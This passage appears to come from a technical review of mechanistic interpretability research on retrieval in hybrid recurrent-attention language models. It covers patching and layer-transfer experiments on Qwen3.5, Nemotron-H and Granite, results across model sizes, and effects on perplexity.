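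Query-building layers from one model can even work in another. Granite 4.0, a hybrid from IBM, uses Mamba-2 instead of Gated DeltaNet. Zeng and colleagues replaced two groups of recurrent layers in a Granite model with the group from Qwen3.5-9B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 0% when the layers were missing and 14% when a linear map alone replaced them. The reverse transfer worked much less well, reaching 46% accuracy, compared with 35% when the layers were missing.

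In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) used questions that do not name the key. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, answering "Where is the ball?" requires first working out the key, "Alice". They copied the vector at the last token from one story into another in which Alice is somewhere else. This should make Alice's location in the second story more likely if the vector holds "Alice", or her location in the first story more likely if it already holds the answer.

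In all twelve models Kale and colleagues tested, the change from key to answer took place mainly in attention. Nemotron-H, a hybrid from NVIDIA, uses attention in only four of the 28 layers that combine information across tokens, but these four accounted for 95% of the change. The recurrent layers carried the key to the attention layers. When the researchers replaced some of the recurrent layers' outputs with those from a run in which the key was Bob, part of the lookup switched to Bob.

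Some retrieval also takes place in the recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues replaced the hidden states there with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this made Alice's new place a more likely answer. They also rearranged the facts to check that the effect followed the person and not the fact's position in the list. Koren and colleagues described this kind of lookup, in which a recurrent state stores values under keys.

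The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where the odds of the new place against the original answer rose by a factor of 2.7. The model's first choice changed only when Kale and colleagues also left out the last attention layer's contribution, which raised the share of stories with a changed first choice by 22 percentage points. The effect was close to zero with room numbers instead of places. A 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model showed the effect, but the 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA derived it from did not, and nobody has explained why.

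Retrieval in these hybrids thus depends mostly on attention, and the recurrent layers mostly determine what to retrieve. We can infer little from this about retrieval in a pure Mamba, which has no attention layer to receive the query and must retrieve the information from its recurrent state.

### Larger models and ordinary text

Zeng and colleagues repeated their patching on six Qwen3.5 models. In models with up to 9 billion parameters, a single group of three recurrent layers controlled what the model retrieved. In the 27-billion-parameter model, no single group did, but patching five groups together redirected 98% of answers. Removing all five left accuracy at 100%, so the model must have other ways to find the answer. In a 35-billion-parameter model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, patching three groups redirected 75% of answers, and removing them reduced accuracy to 34%.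 A circuit found in a small model may be one of several ways a larger model retrieves an answer, and we can't infer from size alone how much the larger model depends on it.

Young's replacement test worked on Mamba-2 with 370 million parameters, where replacement was better than deletion at 88.1% of positions, but it did no better than chance on the larger Qwen3.5-4B. Young attributes the failure to how the autoencoder was trained, so it is still unclear whether the larger model stores information differently.

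Even a complete account of one task can leave out most of what a layer does. Removing the first recurrent layer of Qwen3.5-9B reduced accuracy on the dictionary task to 5%. When Zeng and colleagues then replaced the first three recurrent layers with a linear map that processes each token separately, the model again answered every question correctly, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. The map cannot combine tokens, so the dictionary task evidently does not require these layers to carry information from earlier tokens. Predicting ordinary text requires something that the map lacks and the retrieval circuit does not describe.
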